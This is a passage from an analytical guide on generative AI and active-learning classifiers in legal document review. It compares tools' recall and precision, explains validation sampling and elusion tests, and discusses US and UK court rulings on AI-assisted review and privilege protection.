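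The researchers also provide a better comparison, a classifier they trained on the first-level reviewers' decisions about 2,000 documents and then used to label the rest. It roughly matched aiR at both of aiR's usable settings, and once the documents were in numerical form, it trained and ran in eight seconds. If that holds up elsewhere, much of the language model's apparent advantage came from not letting reviewers reject documents one by one. The classifier's labels also matched the expert's more closely than the reviewers' own decisions did. This is plausible, since a model that learns the general pattern in 2,000 decisions may not reproduce some of the reviewers' individual mistakes.

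Letting reviewers reject documents is still useful, because Brandt might not want to hand thousands of irrelevant internal emails to Norvale, and someone has to look for privileged material before disclosure. The reviewers in the opioid study raised precision from about 9% to 39% but greatly reduced recall. Brandt's senior lawyers could limit that loss by re-reading some of the documents that reviewers reject in the first few days and settling disagreements before they reject thousands more. Ahmadia and colleagues say that quality checks commonly cover 5% to 15% of documents.

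### How far reviewers disagree

Whether the reviewers' rejections were mistakes depends on how much one trusts the expert. Researchers measure agreement between two people by overlap, which is the number of documents both called responsive divided by the number that at least one of them called responsive. In the opioid sample, the expert and the first-level reviewers agreed that about 48 documents were responsive, out of 149 that at least one side called responsive. Their overlap was therefore 0.322, or less than a third.

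Professional reviewers commonly disagree about how to code the same documents. Cormack and Grossman list earlier comparisons with overlaps between 0.158 and 0.350, including one in which two teams re-reviewed documents from a US Justice Department merger investigation. Even one person isn't fully consistent. When a state archivist coded the same documents at different times, the overlap between the two sets of decisions ranged from 0.602 to 0.806, depending on the category.

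aiR does well by this measure. If only its firm positive labels count, leaving out the borderline ones, its overlap with the expert was 0.421. That is higher than the first-level reviewers' 0.322, and higher than the 0.361 for Cormack and Grossman's own classifier. They report the number without making much of it. It may mean that aiR applied the legal test better than the human team, or only that the lawyer who wrote its instructions happened to read the test as the expert did. With one expert and one set of instructions, there is no way to tell.

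After the blind review, Redgrave showed the expert 151 documents that he had called not responsive and aiR had called responsive, this time with aiR's rationale and quotations. He changed ten to responsive and six to borderline, and left the other 135 unchanged. Keeling presents the ten as responsive documents that he had missed and aiR helped him find. Cameron points out that, if so, the expert had originally found only 73 of 83 responsive documents, or 88%, about the same recall as the tool he was grading.

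But no second expert judged the 16 documents independently, so the exercise can't show whether aiR corrected the expert or merely persuaded him. Redgrave also didn't show him arguments against his decisions to call other documents responsive, and he might have changed his mind about some of those too. The re-review could therefore only improve aiR's score. Counting the ten as responsive would raise its precision from 29% to 33%.

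A third possibility is that the expert would have changed some of the 16 anyway. The archivist's decisions shifted between readings with no AI involved. To separate these explanations, Redgrave would have needed to show the expert some documents again without a rationale and others with arguments against his original decision, then have another expert judge the changes.

Cameron goes too far in the other direction by saying that the study has "caught" automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. An expert who rejects the machine's advice 135 times out of 151 isn't obviously deferring to it. Cameron objects that we can't tell whether the reasoning was right or merely convincing, but that objection applies equally to his own diagnosis.

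### An earlier test on 1,600 documents

Keeling and three Redgrave colleagues had already tested aiR on a client's closed case, a response to a regulator's subpoena. They published the results in the same issue of the University of Florida law school's Journal of Technology Law & Policy. They revised the prompt twice, using 50 documents each time, then ran aiR on 1,600 emails and attachments. Two attorneys who had led the original review split the documents between them and decided which were responsive.

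| aiR's label | Documents | Responsive, according to the attorneys |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

This gives 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision when borderline documents are left out. The 88% recall in the opioid study includes them. If they are included here as well, recall rises to 96.2% and precision falls to 58.4%. The published figures of 83.9% and 84.7% replace the 89% and 85% in an earlier draft by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*.

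The standard is weaker than the opioid study's. Redgrave told the two attorneys not to defer to aiR's predictions or the earlier coding, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding them. Only one attorney read each document, so the study can't show how much the two would have disagreed. aiR used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and current models may well do better.

The two studies also show how much precision depends on richness. With borderline documents included, aiR wrongly flagged 37% of the non-responsive documents in the subpoena case and only 17% in the opioid archive. Yet its precision was twice as high in the subpoena case, because 35% of those documents were responsive, compared with 7% of the opioid ones. This arithmetic supports Redgrave, which blames low richness for aiR's poor precision in the opioid study, although Cormack and Grossman say they know of no evidence for this. But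 they reasonably reply that the full opioid archive of 1.4 million documents is probably even less rich, so aiR's precision there would be worse. They also cite older TAR tests in which systems reached precision of 67% to 88% with richness of only 0.3% to 1.5%, so low richness doesn't rule out high precision.

Some failures came from missing information and had little to do with richness. When Redgrave used aiR to sort the documents by issue, one issue covered only 2023. aiR found every document on that issue, but just 18% of those it flagged were correct, because it had no access to the dates stored in the metadata. It also performed poorly on spreadsheets, blank templates and checklists, since the extracted text did not show which boxes someone had ticked. The team stopped using it to sort one type of industry document by issue. Brandt's temperature logs and inspection checklists could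 easily cause the same problems.

### Who gains from the results

Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Redgrave advises clients on eDiscovery and uses generative AI tools in their cases. Relativity sells both tools that Redgrave compared, and its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* promotes the opioid study as independent. The human reviewers came from Cimplifi, a review company that also sells AI-assisted services. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) calls the company a neutral participant and says its reviewers didn't know they were part of a study, which at least removes one source of bias.

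Ahmadia and colleagues' account of prompted review has a similar background. Three of its five authors listed Relativity as their employer on an earlier paper, *Beyond the Bar*, by Omrani, Yang and colleagues. That paper reported 96% recall for a language model and about 55% for human reviewers.

Cormack and Grossman have a trademarked method to defend, and they designed the classifier that did so well in their reanalysis. They have also argued with Keeling's side before. Gronvall and Huber-Fliflet (2021) defended an article, written with Keeling, against Grossman and Cormack's charge that it contained a "material error". The article had argued that review by human attorneys significantly improves a production. Six years later, Keeling's data are the best evidence that such review can make a production much less complete.

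Redgrave deserves credit for giving its data to two likely critics, and anyone can check most of the reanalysis by arithmetic. But Redgrave keeps its opioid prompts confidential, so nobody outside the firm can repeat the aiR half of the experiment. The opioid litigation was also famous, so a language model's training data may have covered it, but won't have covered Brandt's trailers.

### Choosing between the methods

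Prompted review and active learning may not be worth using on a very small collection. Sexton suggests that below about 1,000 documents, the time spent writing and testing prompts may cancel out the saving. Active learning needs enough documents to learn from. English practitioners at a roundtable with Fiona Campbell of the law firm Fieldfisher called it less suitable for small disputes, or for cases with many issues or documents that need a lot of context. Prompted review therefore looks most attractive for collections of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of documents with several subtle issues, where reviewers would otherwise spend much of the budget training a classifier.

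The price of running the model matters more in larger collections. eDiscovery Today's *More Accurate (Gen)AI Doesn’t Always Reduce Total Document Review Costs* summarises a comparison by Jeremy Pickens of the legal services company Elevate. Pickens assumes that the software charge per document is nothing for traditional TAR and $0.10 for generative AI, and that either takes 20 hours of expert time. At that price, running a generative model on Brandt's enlarged collection of 500,000 documents would cost $50,000, enough to pay first-level reviewers to read 33,000 documents at the $1.50 used earlier.

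Whether that is a good deal depends on richness. Suppose the model performs like the tool in Brandt's earlier budget and reviewers read everything it flags. At 5% richness, they would read about 41,000 documents, and active learning would be cheaper if it reached the same recall with fewer than about 74,000 readings, or 80% more. At 20% richness, they would read about 98,000 documents, and active learning would be cheaper only if it required less than 34% more reading. This is why Pickens argues that better precision saves most in rich collections, since there is much less reading to save when few documents are responsive.

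The $0.10 is an assumption, because Relativity would not tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges for use beyond a subscription's allowance. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* reports that the vendor DecoverAI tested nine models in June 2026, and that running them cost between $0.0012 and $0.0813 per document. For Brandt, that would be $600 to about $41,000 before the vendor's margin. The most expensive model came second to last for accuracy, but one run on 100 documents is far too little to rank models, so the price range is the more useful finding.

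The comparison changes if Brandt accepts the software's labels without a first-level reading, as LinkedIn did in *Schulte*. The choice is then between a $50,000 model run and a classifier trained on 2,000 documents, which reviewers could code for $3,000. Cormack and Grossman's results favour the classifier, but they come from a single case and from its inventors. Brandt's lawyers could try both on the same random sample before paying for a full run.

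The choice may also depend on whether a court or regulator has to approve the method. In *AI and the evolution of document review and production*, McQuillen and McCann (2026) prefer active learning in such cases because courts have endorsed it for longer.

The last difference is how finely the lawyers can set the cutoff. A classifier ranks every document, so they can move down the list a little at a time and weigh each extra batch of responsive documents against the extra reading required. aiR sorts documents into a few broad levels, and Cormack and Grossman found only two usable cutoffs in the opioid data. Sexton's team gained some flexibility by scoring ten issues separately, so each could have its own cutoff. With a single score, if the lawyers in the subpoena case had wanted 90% recall, they would have had to choose between 83.9% and 96.2%. The higher figure would have added 368 documents,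 299 of them non-responsive.

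## Testing a document review by sampling

Whichever method Brandt's lawyers choose, they will probably discard several hundred thousand documents that nobody has read, so they need to estimate how many of those were responsive. To do this, a lawyer codes a random sample, and the team compares those decisions with the review's. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but estimated recall can change by tens of percentage points depending on which documents go into the sample. American judges disagree about how much of this testing the other side may see.

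### Drawing and coding the sample

Brandt's side normally draws the sample, because it holds the documents. The software picks the sample at random, but a lawyer who dislikes the first result could draw another and report only that one. This is a good reason to write a validation plan before the review starts, as Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues advise in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*. The plan records which documents the sample will come from, who will code it, how much uncertainty is acceptable and what result would require more work.

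The sample shouldn't include documents that the team used to train the classifier or refine the prompts, since the tool will usually do better on those. In Ahmadia and colleagues' worked example, the coders are senior attorneys who took no part in the original review and can't see its labels. Even with the labels hidden, a coder who knows that every document comes from the discard pile will expect to find nothing. Mixing in documents from the other piles avoids this.

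After this blind reading, Ahmadia and colleagues propose showing the coders every document on which they and the review disagreed, letting them change their minds, and logging each change. This can correct real mistakes, but as in Redgrave's re-review, any change can only improve the review's score. In the worked example, a sample of 1,600 documents contains 400 responsive ones, of which the review found 350, for a recall of 87.5%. If the coders then decided that 20 of the 50 misses weren't responsive, recall would rise to 92%, although the review had found no more documents. Brandt's lawyers should report both figures.

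### Sampling one pile or all three

Active learning leaves three piles of documents: those reviewers accepted, those they rejected, and those nobody read. Lawyers often run an elusion test, which samples only the unread pile. Douglas Forrest, an eDiscovery consultant who advises plaintiffs, uses an invented example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* to show what this test misses.

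| | Coded responsive | Coded non-responsive | Never read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Responsive in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 | 690 |
| Estimated responsive documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 | 605,000 |

(Forrest's own table gives the last total as 530,000, which is an error in addition. His text uses the correct figure.)

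A lawyer who samples only the unread pile estimates that it holds 80,000 responsive documents and assumes that the reviewers got everything else right. The estimated recall is then 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three piles gives an estimate of 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

Almost all of the drop in recall comes from counting the 300,000 responsive documents that reviewers wrongly rejected. Removing the 25,000 documents that they wrongly accepted lowers recall only from 76% to 74%.

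Forrest chose a dramatic case, in which 40% of the rejected documents were responsive. In the opioid review described earlier, the figure was about 4%. At that rate, Forrest's example would have 30,000 wrongly rejected documents and a recall of 67%. A nine-point error still matters, but a court would probably view 67% very differently from 37%.

Sampling each pile separately (stratified sampling) can also give a tighter estimate for the same amount of reading. Forrest's sample of 3,000 documents gave a recall estimate of 37%, plus or minus about 2.6 points. A simple random sample of 3,000 from the whole collection would have a margin of about 5 points. Ahmadia and colleagues still recommend simple random sampling for most cases because it is easier to run and explain, which seems reasonable when the lawyers can review a large enough sample.

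Forrest also lists results from a real review of 169,000 documents, which O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) analysed in their comparison of TAR tools.

| Recall from the unread pile only | Recall from all piles | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 65% | 29 points |
| 89% | 69% | 20 points |
| 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| 67% | 42% | 25 points |
| 91% | 55% | 36 points |

Forrest gives these as examples, not as an average, and he may well have picked the worst. Grossman and Cormack, two of the study's five authors, had already criticised such tests. But Redgrave's 2026 study, by a firm that often disagrees with them, found a gap as large as the biggest of these, 100% against 64%. That supports the finding, but on only one more collection. No survey across many kinds of case appears to exist, so nobody can say how large the error usually is.

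The problem is smaller in prompted review when the software's labels are final, because there are no later rejections by reviewers to overlook. Every document is either flagged or discarded, so if an independent lawyer codes a sample from each group, the result applies to all the documents the model sorted.

### Recall across several stages

Even a sample of everything the model sorted can miss many responsive documents, because lawyers often use search terms to shrink the collection first. Suppose Brandt's collection has 100 responsive documents, and 50 of them contain a search term. If the review finds 70% of those 50, it finds 35 documents, so recall for the whole process is 35%. A lawyer who sampled only the documents that went into the review would report 70%.

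The multiplication is exact as long as the lawyers measure the second stage on the documents that passed the first. Improving the review can't make up for poor search terms, because even a perfect model would find only 50 of the 100 documents. Forrest, who uses the same percentages, calls 50% a generous estimate for search terms, and the 20% recall in Blair and Maron's experiment suggests he may be right.

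Ahmadia and colleagues tell lawyers to draw the final sample from "all reviewed documents". Taken literally, that excludes any documents the search terms removed, including the March email. Brandt's lawyers should sample the full collection from before the search, or take an extra sample from the documents that matched no search terms.

### How many documents to sample

Lawyers often say that 385 documents are enough for a margin of error of 5 points at 95% confidence. The number comes from a standard formula, in which *p* is the proportion to be estimated:

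sample size = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ 0.05²

The result is largest, at about 385, when *p* is 50%. But Ahmadia and colleagues point out that recall is a proportion of the responsive documents, so the sample needs 385 *responsive* documents. The total sample size therefore depends on richness. The costs below use the earlier price of $5 for each document a senior lawyer reads.

| Richness | Random documents needed | Cost |
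|---|---|---|
| 7.3% (the opioid sample) | about 5,300 | $26,500 |
| 5% (Brandt's estimate) | 7,700 | $38,500 |
| 1% | 38,500 | $192,500 |

At 1% richness, the test would cost more than the $162,000 Brandt expected to pay for its whole review. These are worst-case figures. A review with recall near 80% needs only about 246 responsive documents for the same margin. For Brandt, that means reading about 4,900 documents, which would cost roughly $25,000.

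If Brandt's lawyers misunderstood the rule and sampled 385 documents in total, they would expect only about 19 responsive ones. If the review had found 15 of those, estimated recall would be 79%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 54% to 94%, which is too wide to tell a poor review from an excellent one.

When responsive documents are rare, lawyers may have to accept a wide interval. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of 500,000 documents with 2% richness, or about 10,000 responsive documents. The review flags 8,500 documents. The lawyers sample 1,500 of the remaining 491,500 and find ten responsive, so elusion is 0.67% and the review missed an estimated 3,290 responsive documents. Estimated recall is therefore 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%.

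Even this is too optimistic, because the 10,000 used in the calculation is itself an estimate. If the lawyers had found 20 responsive documents in an initial sample of 1,000, for example, the true number could plausibly be between about 6,000 and 15,000.

A review may also have missed many responsive documents even if the sample contains none. If a lawyer reads 300 discarded documents and finds no responsive ones, elusion is probably below 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, by a shortcut called the rule of three. In the collection just described, 1% of the discard pile is about 4,900 documents, which is nearly half the number of all the responsive documents.

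Elusion limits in court protocols have the same weakness. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes an order in the California case *James v. Cerebras* that sets a maximum elusion rate of 3%. At 2% richness, a party could discard every document and stay under that limit. The Cerebras protocol has other safeguards, including logs of how the lawyers changed their prompts, but an elusion limit is of little use unless the parties also know the richness.

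### Courts that required fuller sampling

Forrest took his sample sizes from the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation in Illinois. Maura Grossman, a special master the court had appointed to help manage the case, wrote its validation protocol in January 2018. It required the parties to sample 500 documents coded responsive, 500 coded non-responsive and 2,000 that nobody had read.

Seven years later, a New Jersey judge ordered the same approach in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation (No. 2:23-md-03080). According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025), the parties disagreed about parts of the active-learning protocol proposed by Express Scripts, a defendant, including how to train the model and what recall to aim for. Express Scripts wanted to validate its review with an elusion test.

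Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh was reluctant to impose the other side's metrics on a responding party, but found that Express Scripts had not shown its method to be reasonable and that the method risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". In the passage that ACEDS reproduces, Singh then ordered the company to follow the *Broiler Chicken* process, with a sample from the full set of documents. Exterro suggests in its summary that the court avoided dictating a specific method, which is hard to reconcile with that order.

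The third case Forrest relies on, a group of lawsuits against Uber over sexual assaults on passengers (No. 3:23-md-03084), is less clear. Forrest writes that the California court rejected Uber's proposal to sample only the unread pile. He cites an order from May 2024, but his footnote lists it under the insulin case's docket number. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024), issued that March, does not support his account. Uber had already promised in its draft to report how many responsive documents the sample contained from each of the three piles. The two sides mostly disagreed about who could check Uber's coding.

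The plaintiffs won on that point. Their reviewers could code every non-privileged document in the validation sample without seeing Uber's labels, and the parties would log their disagreements and ask the court to decide any they couldn't resolve. Competent lawyers often disagree about relevance, so the plaintiffs' coding could easily produce a much lower recall figure than Uber's. The parties could at least use the log to see which documents account for the difference.

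The plaintiffs also wanted the parties to discuss further work if estimated recall fell below 80%. Uber objected that hardly any TAR process could meet that benchmark. The court kept the 80% trigger but added that recall below 70% would not necessarily make a review inadequate, and that recall between 70% and 80% would not necessarily make it adequate. Adequacy would depend on the number and nature of the missed documents. This makes the result harder to predict, but it is a better rule than a fixed pass mark, under which missing the March email would count the same as missing a duplicate invoice.

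Uber could still use search terms before active learning, but it had to validate them too. The court also told the parties to work out how to measure "end-to-end recall", which accounts for documents missed by search terms, the software or human reviewers. The court based this requirement partly on Uber's duty to certify its production.

These orders don't amount to a general rule. Ahmadia and colleagues also cite *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), in which an Illinois court found an elusion test useful for checking a production. Validation came up again in the *Zelis* litigation, where the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2026) lists search-term validation and TAR validation among the remaining disputes they wanted the court to settle in July.

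### Schulte v. LinkedIn

The most prominent recent ruling, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, reached the opposite result. Subscribers to LinkedIn's Premium service accuse the company of monopolising professional social networking and overcharging them. On 15 May 2026, LinkedIn gave them the 25 search strings it would run over its files and said it would use Relativity's aiR on the documents that matched. When they asked for more detail, LinkedIn described the workflow outlined earlier, in which aiR would make the final decisions on 204,444 documents without a training set and people would check samples from each category.

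According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the plaintiffs asked the court to stop LinkedIn from using search strings first, to make it run aiR over the complete files of all 19 employees whose documents it was searching, and to make it disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of human reviewers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order signed on 30 June and filed the next day.

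The plaintiffs had argued that culling the collection with search strings was wrong in principle, but had not shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow. Beeler held that searching first was reasonable and proportionate. The files of just two employees came to about 800 gigabytes, so running aiR over everyone's would have meant processing several terabytes. But Beeler ordered the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to raise specific objections later.

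Judge Beeler gave two reasons for refusing the metrics, both quoted at length in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied*. One was that the parties' existing order on electronic documents only required each side to disclose that it was using TAR. Beeler treated aiR as a form of TAR, so LinkedIn had already done more than the order required.

The other was that the plaintiffs were asking for "discovery on discovery", meaning evidence about how an opponent searched its files rather than about the dispute itself. Courts generally disfavour this unless the requesting party can show a specific deficiency in what it has received. The only deficiency the plaintiffs identified was the size of the population, and Beeler ruled that 204,444 documents was not, by itself, a reason to order an audit.

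DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. That is true only in a limited sense because, as DLA Piper acknowledges, the plaintiffs never challenged aiR's role and the judge never questioned it. The court therefore didn't decide whether a language model should be used to make those final decisions, and it had no recall figure to show how well aiR performed. The order also doesn't bind other courts.

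LinkedIn's workflow may still have been sound. If independent lawyers coded the samples from every category without seeing aiR's labels, LinkedIn could have estimated recall properly for the 204,444 documents. It would have needed another sample to learn what the search strings had removed. The plaintiffs don't know whether LinkedIn took either step.

The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal took a more cautious view in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025. According to ComplexDiscovery, which relies on a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the tribunal neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review. It considered the technology neither experimental nor generally inappropriate where it assists human reviewers under rigorous checks, but doubted whether language models could handle such a complex case.

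The tribunal accepted AI as an aid to human review, while LinkedIn gave it the final decision. The English approach isn't necessarily better for the party waiting for documents. In the opioid study, human reviewers rejected about a third of the responsive documents that the software had found. Having people make each decision protects Meta from handing over irrelevant material more reliably than it protects the claimant from missing relevant documents. A sample from the whole collection would be useful under either approach.

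### Who gets to see the results

Commentators at large law firms mostly welcomed *Schulte*. Davies, Wenzel and Guruli (2026), in *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools*, call it "welcome guidance", and New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) notes that the court required no special approval or heightened scrutiny for the new technology. Holland & Knight (2026) argue more generally that a company's use of AI to cut the cost of producing documents shouldn't oblige it to search more widely. Even if AI makes data cheaper to read, they say, collecting and storing it is still expensive, and searching some devices intrudes on people's private lives.

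This is a good argument against making LinkedIn run aiR over several terabytes, but a much weaker one against disclosing an elusion estimate. LinkedIn already planned to have people check samples, so it probably had most of the figures, and sending them to the plaintiffs would have cost almost nothing.

The expense comes from arguments over the result. If Brandt reports recall of 70%, Norvale will ask how Brandt's lawyers defined "responsive", then ask to see the sample, then dispute individual documents. Brandt's lawyers could spend weeks defending decisions about emails that neither side would ever use at trial. They would also have to show Norvale internal documents that it has no right to receive, since a sample of the discard pile is mostly made up of such documents.

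Another problem is that the prompts given to a language model may reveal what Brandt's lawyers consider important. Ahmadia and colleagues argue that lawyers will be slower to adopt these tools if courts may force them to hand over their prompts. They suggest disclosing the general method, the sample size, and the recall and precision estimates with their confidence intervals, while protecting the reasoning behind the prompts and any detailed analysis of errors. This division is sensible, even allowing for their ties to Relativity. Disclosing the method could also help Brandt, since a court may be less willing to order a second review if Norvale agreed to the method at the start.

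Norvale, the requesting party, can't measure elusion itself because only Brandt has the discarded documents. Under the reasoning in *Schulte*, Norvale must identify a specific deficiency before it can see the figures that would best reveal one. Ahmadia and colleagues cite the *Domestic Airline Travel* antitrust case (2018) as an example of validation metrics exposing significant deficiencies in a party's review.

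Two days after Beeler signed the *Schulte* order, another magistrate judge in the same district was more sympathetic to this problem. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) describes *FTC v. Uber*, a case separate from the passenger litigation. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that Uber would produce only about 72,000 documents, which it called "shockingly low", while Uber estimated about 156,000. Uber's reviewers were marking about 10% of documents responsive, which could mean that the search terms were too broad or that the reviewers were too strict.

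Judge Thomas Hixson said there was "no real way to answer that question without data". He ordered Uber to hand over 300 randomly chosen non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the initial training set. Uber argued that these were protected as its lawyers' work product. Hixson replied that, by that logic, the responsive documents would be protected too and no one would ever have to produce anything. He refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, because the production deadline was 11 days away.

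The FTC's complaint also rested largely on a document count, so the evidence alone doesn't easily explain why the two rulings differ. The parties' agreements may explain part of the difference. Berman and colleagues note that the *Schulte* court limited disclosure to what the protocol required, and they describe earlier TAR decisions as "split" on how much a party must reveal. The requests also differed, since the FTC wanted to see how reviewers had trained the software, while the LinkedIn plaintiffs wanted statistics about a tool that had no training set.

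Hixson's remedy takes little work and checks reviewers' rejections, which an elusion test overlooks. If 4% of the Uber reviewers' rejections were wrong, as in the opioid collection, the FTC should find about 12 errors in its sample of 300. If it finds none, the error rate is probably below 1%. But the sample covers only early decisions, so the FTC can't use it to measure the recall of the finished review.

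In *James v. Cerebras*, the parties avoided this kind of dispute by agreeing to exchange prompts, elusion rates and error rates. They also agreed that if one side applied search terms before AI review, the other could sample the excluded documents. The judge approved terms that both sides had accepted, so Minerva26 overstates the conflict when it contrasts the case with *Schulte* as a sign of "opposite instincts" among judges in the same district. Minerva26 is more persuasive in advising parties that want these figures to negotiate for them at the start of the case.

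If Norvale doesn't get such an agreement, it will have to look for gaps from outside. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing a production with other sources and looking for missing people and email threads. Forrest expects AI to make this much easier, for instance by flagging attachments that are mentioned in a produced email but missing from the production, or months in which an employee seems to have written almost nothing. If Brandt's engineers had complained to their old compressor supplier, Norvale could subpoena the supplier and find the complaint in its files. But the March email went from one Brandt engineer to another, so unless someone forwarded it or mentioned it in a document that Brandt did produce, Norvale would have no evidence that the email existed.

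## Protecting privileged and confidential material

The March email isn't privileged. One engineer wrote it to another without involving a lawyer, so if Brandt's lawyers find it, they have to hand it over. But Brandt's files will also hold its exchanges with its lawyers about the cooling failures, and many of those fall within Norvale's request too. Brandt may withhold them if someone identifies them in time. If Brandt accepts the software's responsiveness labels, as LinkedIn did, the privilege review may be the only time anyone reads these documents before Norvale does. ComplexDiscovery notes that the *Schulte* order does not describe LinkedIn's privilege review.

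### Why privilege is harder to classify

In American law, attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that were made to get or give legal advice and kept confidential. Work-product protection separately covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation. A reviewer can usually tell from a document's text whether it is responsive, because that depends mostly on its subject. Privilege also depends on who the people involved are, why they were writing and who else has seen the document.

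Suppose Brandt's head of engineering emails the in-house lawyer to ask whether the company must warn buyers about the cooling fault. That email is privileged. If someone forwards it to the compressor supplier, it has probably lost its protection, although the words are the same. Copying a delivery schedule to the same lawyer doesn't make it privileged. But a message between two engineers that reads "legal wants us to hold the notice until Friday" may well be privileged, even though no lawyer sent or received it.

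Purpose can be the hardest of these to establish. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), an employment case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti had to decide whether two internal investigation reports were ordinary company business or preparation for litigation. He read both reports privately, along with two declarations supporting the privilege claims, and concluded that the reports were protected. An AI tool working from the reports alone would not have had the declarations.

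Mistakes in privilege review also do more harm. If Brandt's review misses one responsive document, Norvale usually has others like it, but Norvale could learn from a single privileged memo how strong Brandt's own lawyers think the case is. Suppose 2,000 of Brandt's 25,000 responsive documents are privileged. A tool with 95% recall, which would be excellent for responsiveness, would let 100 of them through.

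### Reviewing for privilege

Lawyers have long used keywords to find privileged documents. *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* (2021) describes the common practice of searching for words such as "attorney", "counsel" and "legal", then presuming the matching documents are privileged until lawyers check them. Gronvall (2019), in *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms*, notes that most of the documents these searches return aren't privileged, and that writing a complete keyword list requires detailed knowledge of the data. A search for "legal" might find the engineers' message about the notice, but it would also return thousands of emails with the word in their automatic footers.

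With a language model, Brandt's review would go roughly like this:

1. The lawyers list every lawyer, law firm and outside organisation in the documents, with their email domains, and decide whether each is on Brandt's side, against it or neutral.
2. They search for those names and domains, for legal terms, and for any sensitive documents they already know about.
3. They run the tool on everything due for production. It predicts whether each document is privileged and explains why.
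4. Lawyers read the documents the tool finds doubtful and the high-risk groups, such as the in-house lawyer's mailbox and any legal advice that went to outsiders.
5. They read a random sample of the documents the tool cleared.
6. They write a privilege log, which lists what Brandt is withholding in enough detail for Norvale to challenge it. A model can draft the entries, but a lawyer should check that none of them gives away the advice.

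Before the first production, they should also have a clawback order in place, which lets Brandt recover privileged documents it hands over by mistake.

The sample in step 5 can show that the tool is missing privileged documents but, as with sampling the discard pile in a responsiveness review, it won't find most of them. Reading the high-risk groups is probably a better way to find the worst mistakes.

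### Measured results and practitioners' reports

The most detailed recent account of such a review is Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), which describes an antitrust case where one of the firm's lawyers used Relativity's aiR for Privilege on roughly 500,000 documents. The tool needs no written prompt, but someone has to classify the people and organisations first, which took a lawyer nearly two weeks. The author found the tool's categories very useful for deciding what to check, but made little use of its written rationales. One category held messages to or from a lawyer that contained no apparent legal advice, and another held documents with legal jargon but no apparent lawyer.

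The firm puts the saving at about 75% of the estimated cost of having contract lawyers read every document, the most expensive alternative. A keyword screen would also have avoided much of that reading, and the author concedes that other approaches, such as a trained classifier, may be cheaper in some cases. More importantly, the account gives no recall or precision figures. The author says Relativity's claim that the tool favours recall over precision "bore out", but the evidence given is that it flagged a great deal that people had to check, and a tool can flag too much and still miss privileged documents.

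The most recent controlled test concerns a different privilege, deliberative process, which lets American agencies withhold their internal policy discussions from people who request government records. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact*, compared eight ways of prompting a small language model to classify sentences. The best combined step-by-step reasoning with examples based on earlier errors, and it beat previous classifiers on recall and on F2, a score that combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight.

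This is encouraging for that task, but it may not carry over to Brandt's. Patti points out in *Warner* that a factual summary may fall outside the deliberative process privilege because it isn't deliberative, whereas a lawyer's compilation of facts can be protected work product. A model that had learned to release factual passages would therefore wrongly release some of Brandt's documents.

Lawyers also can't use results from responsiveness tests to judge how well AI identifies privileged documents. In DecoverAI's test on 100 documents, the model with the highest recall found 26 of the 27 responsive documents but flagged 58 documents in total. ComplexDiscovery treats DecoverAI's recommendations about which model to use for privilege as hypotheses, because nobody had labelled the test documents for privilege. For now, the case for AI privilege review rests on practitioners' experience of saving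 time, and there is little public evidence of how many privileged documents it misses.

### Getting a document back

Under Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that inadvertently produces a privileged document keeps its privilege if it took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and promptly took reasonable steps to fix it. Once notified, the other side must return, set aside or destroy the document, and may not use it until the privilege claim is resolved. Brandt would have difficulty showing that its steps were reasonable, because it would have to defend its whole privilege review before a judge who already knows that the review failed.

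In *Mt. Hawley v. Felman*, an insurance dispute in West Virginia, Felman mistakenly produced an especially sensitive email to its opponent, together with 377 other privileged items. According to Decover's *Generative AI*, the court found that Felman had neither tested a sample of the production nor run simple keyword searches for documents it knew to be sensitive. Felman learned of the mistake from the other side. The court ruled in 2010 that Felman had waived its privilege in the email, so its opponent could use it. No language model was involved, but a lawyer who relied on a model's privilege labels without checking a sample of them would be open to the same criticism.

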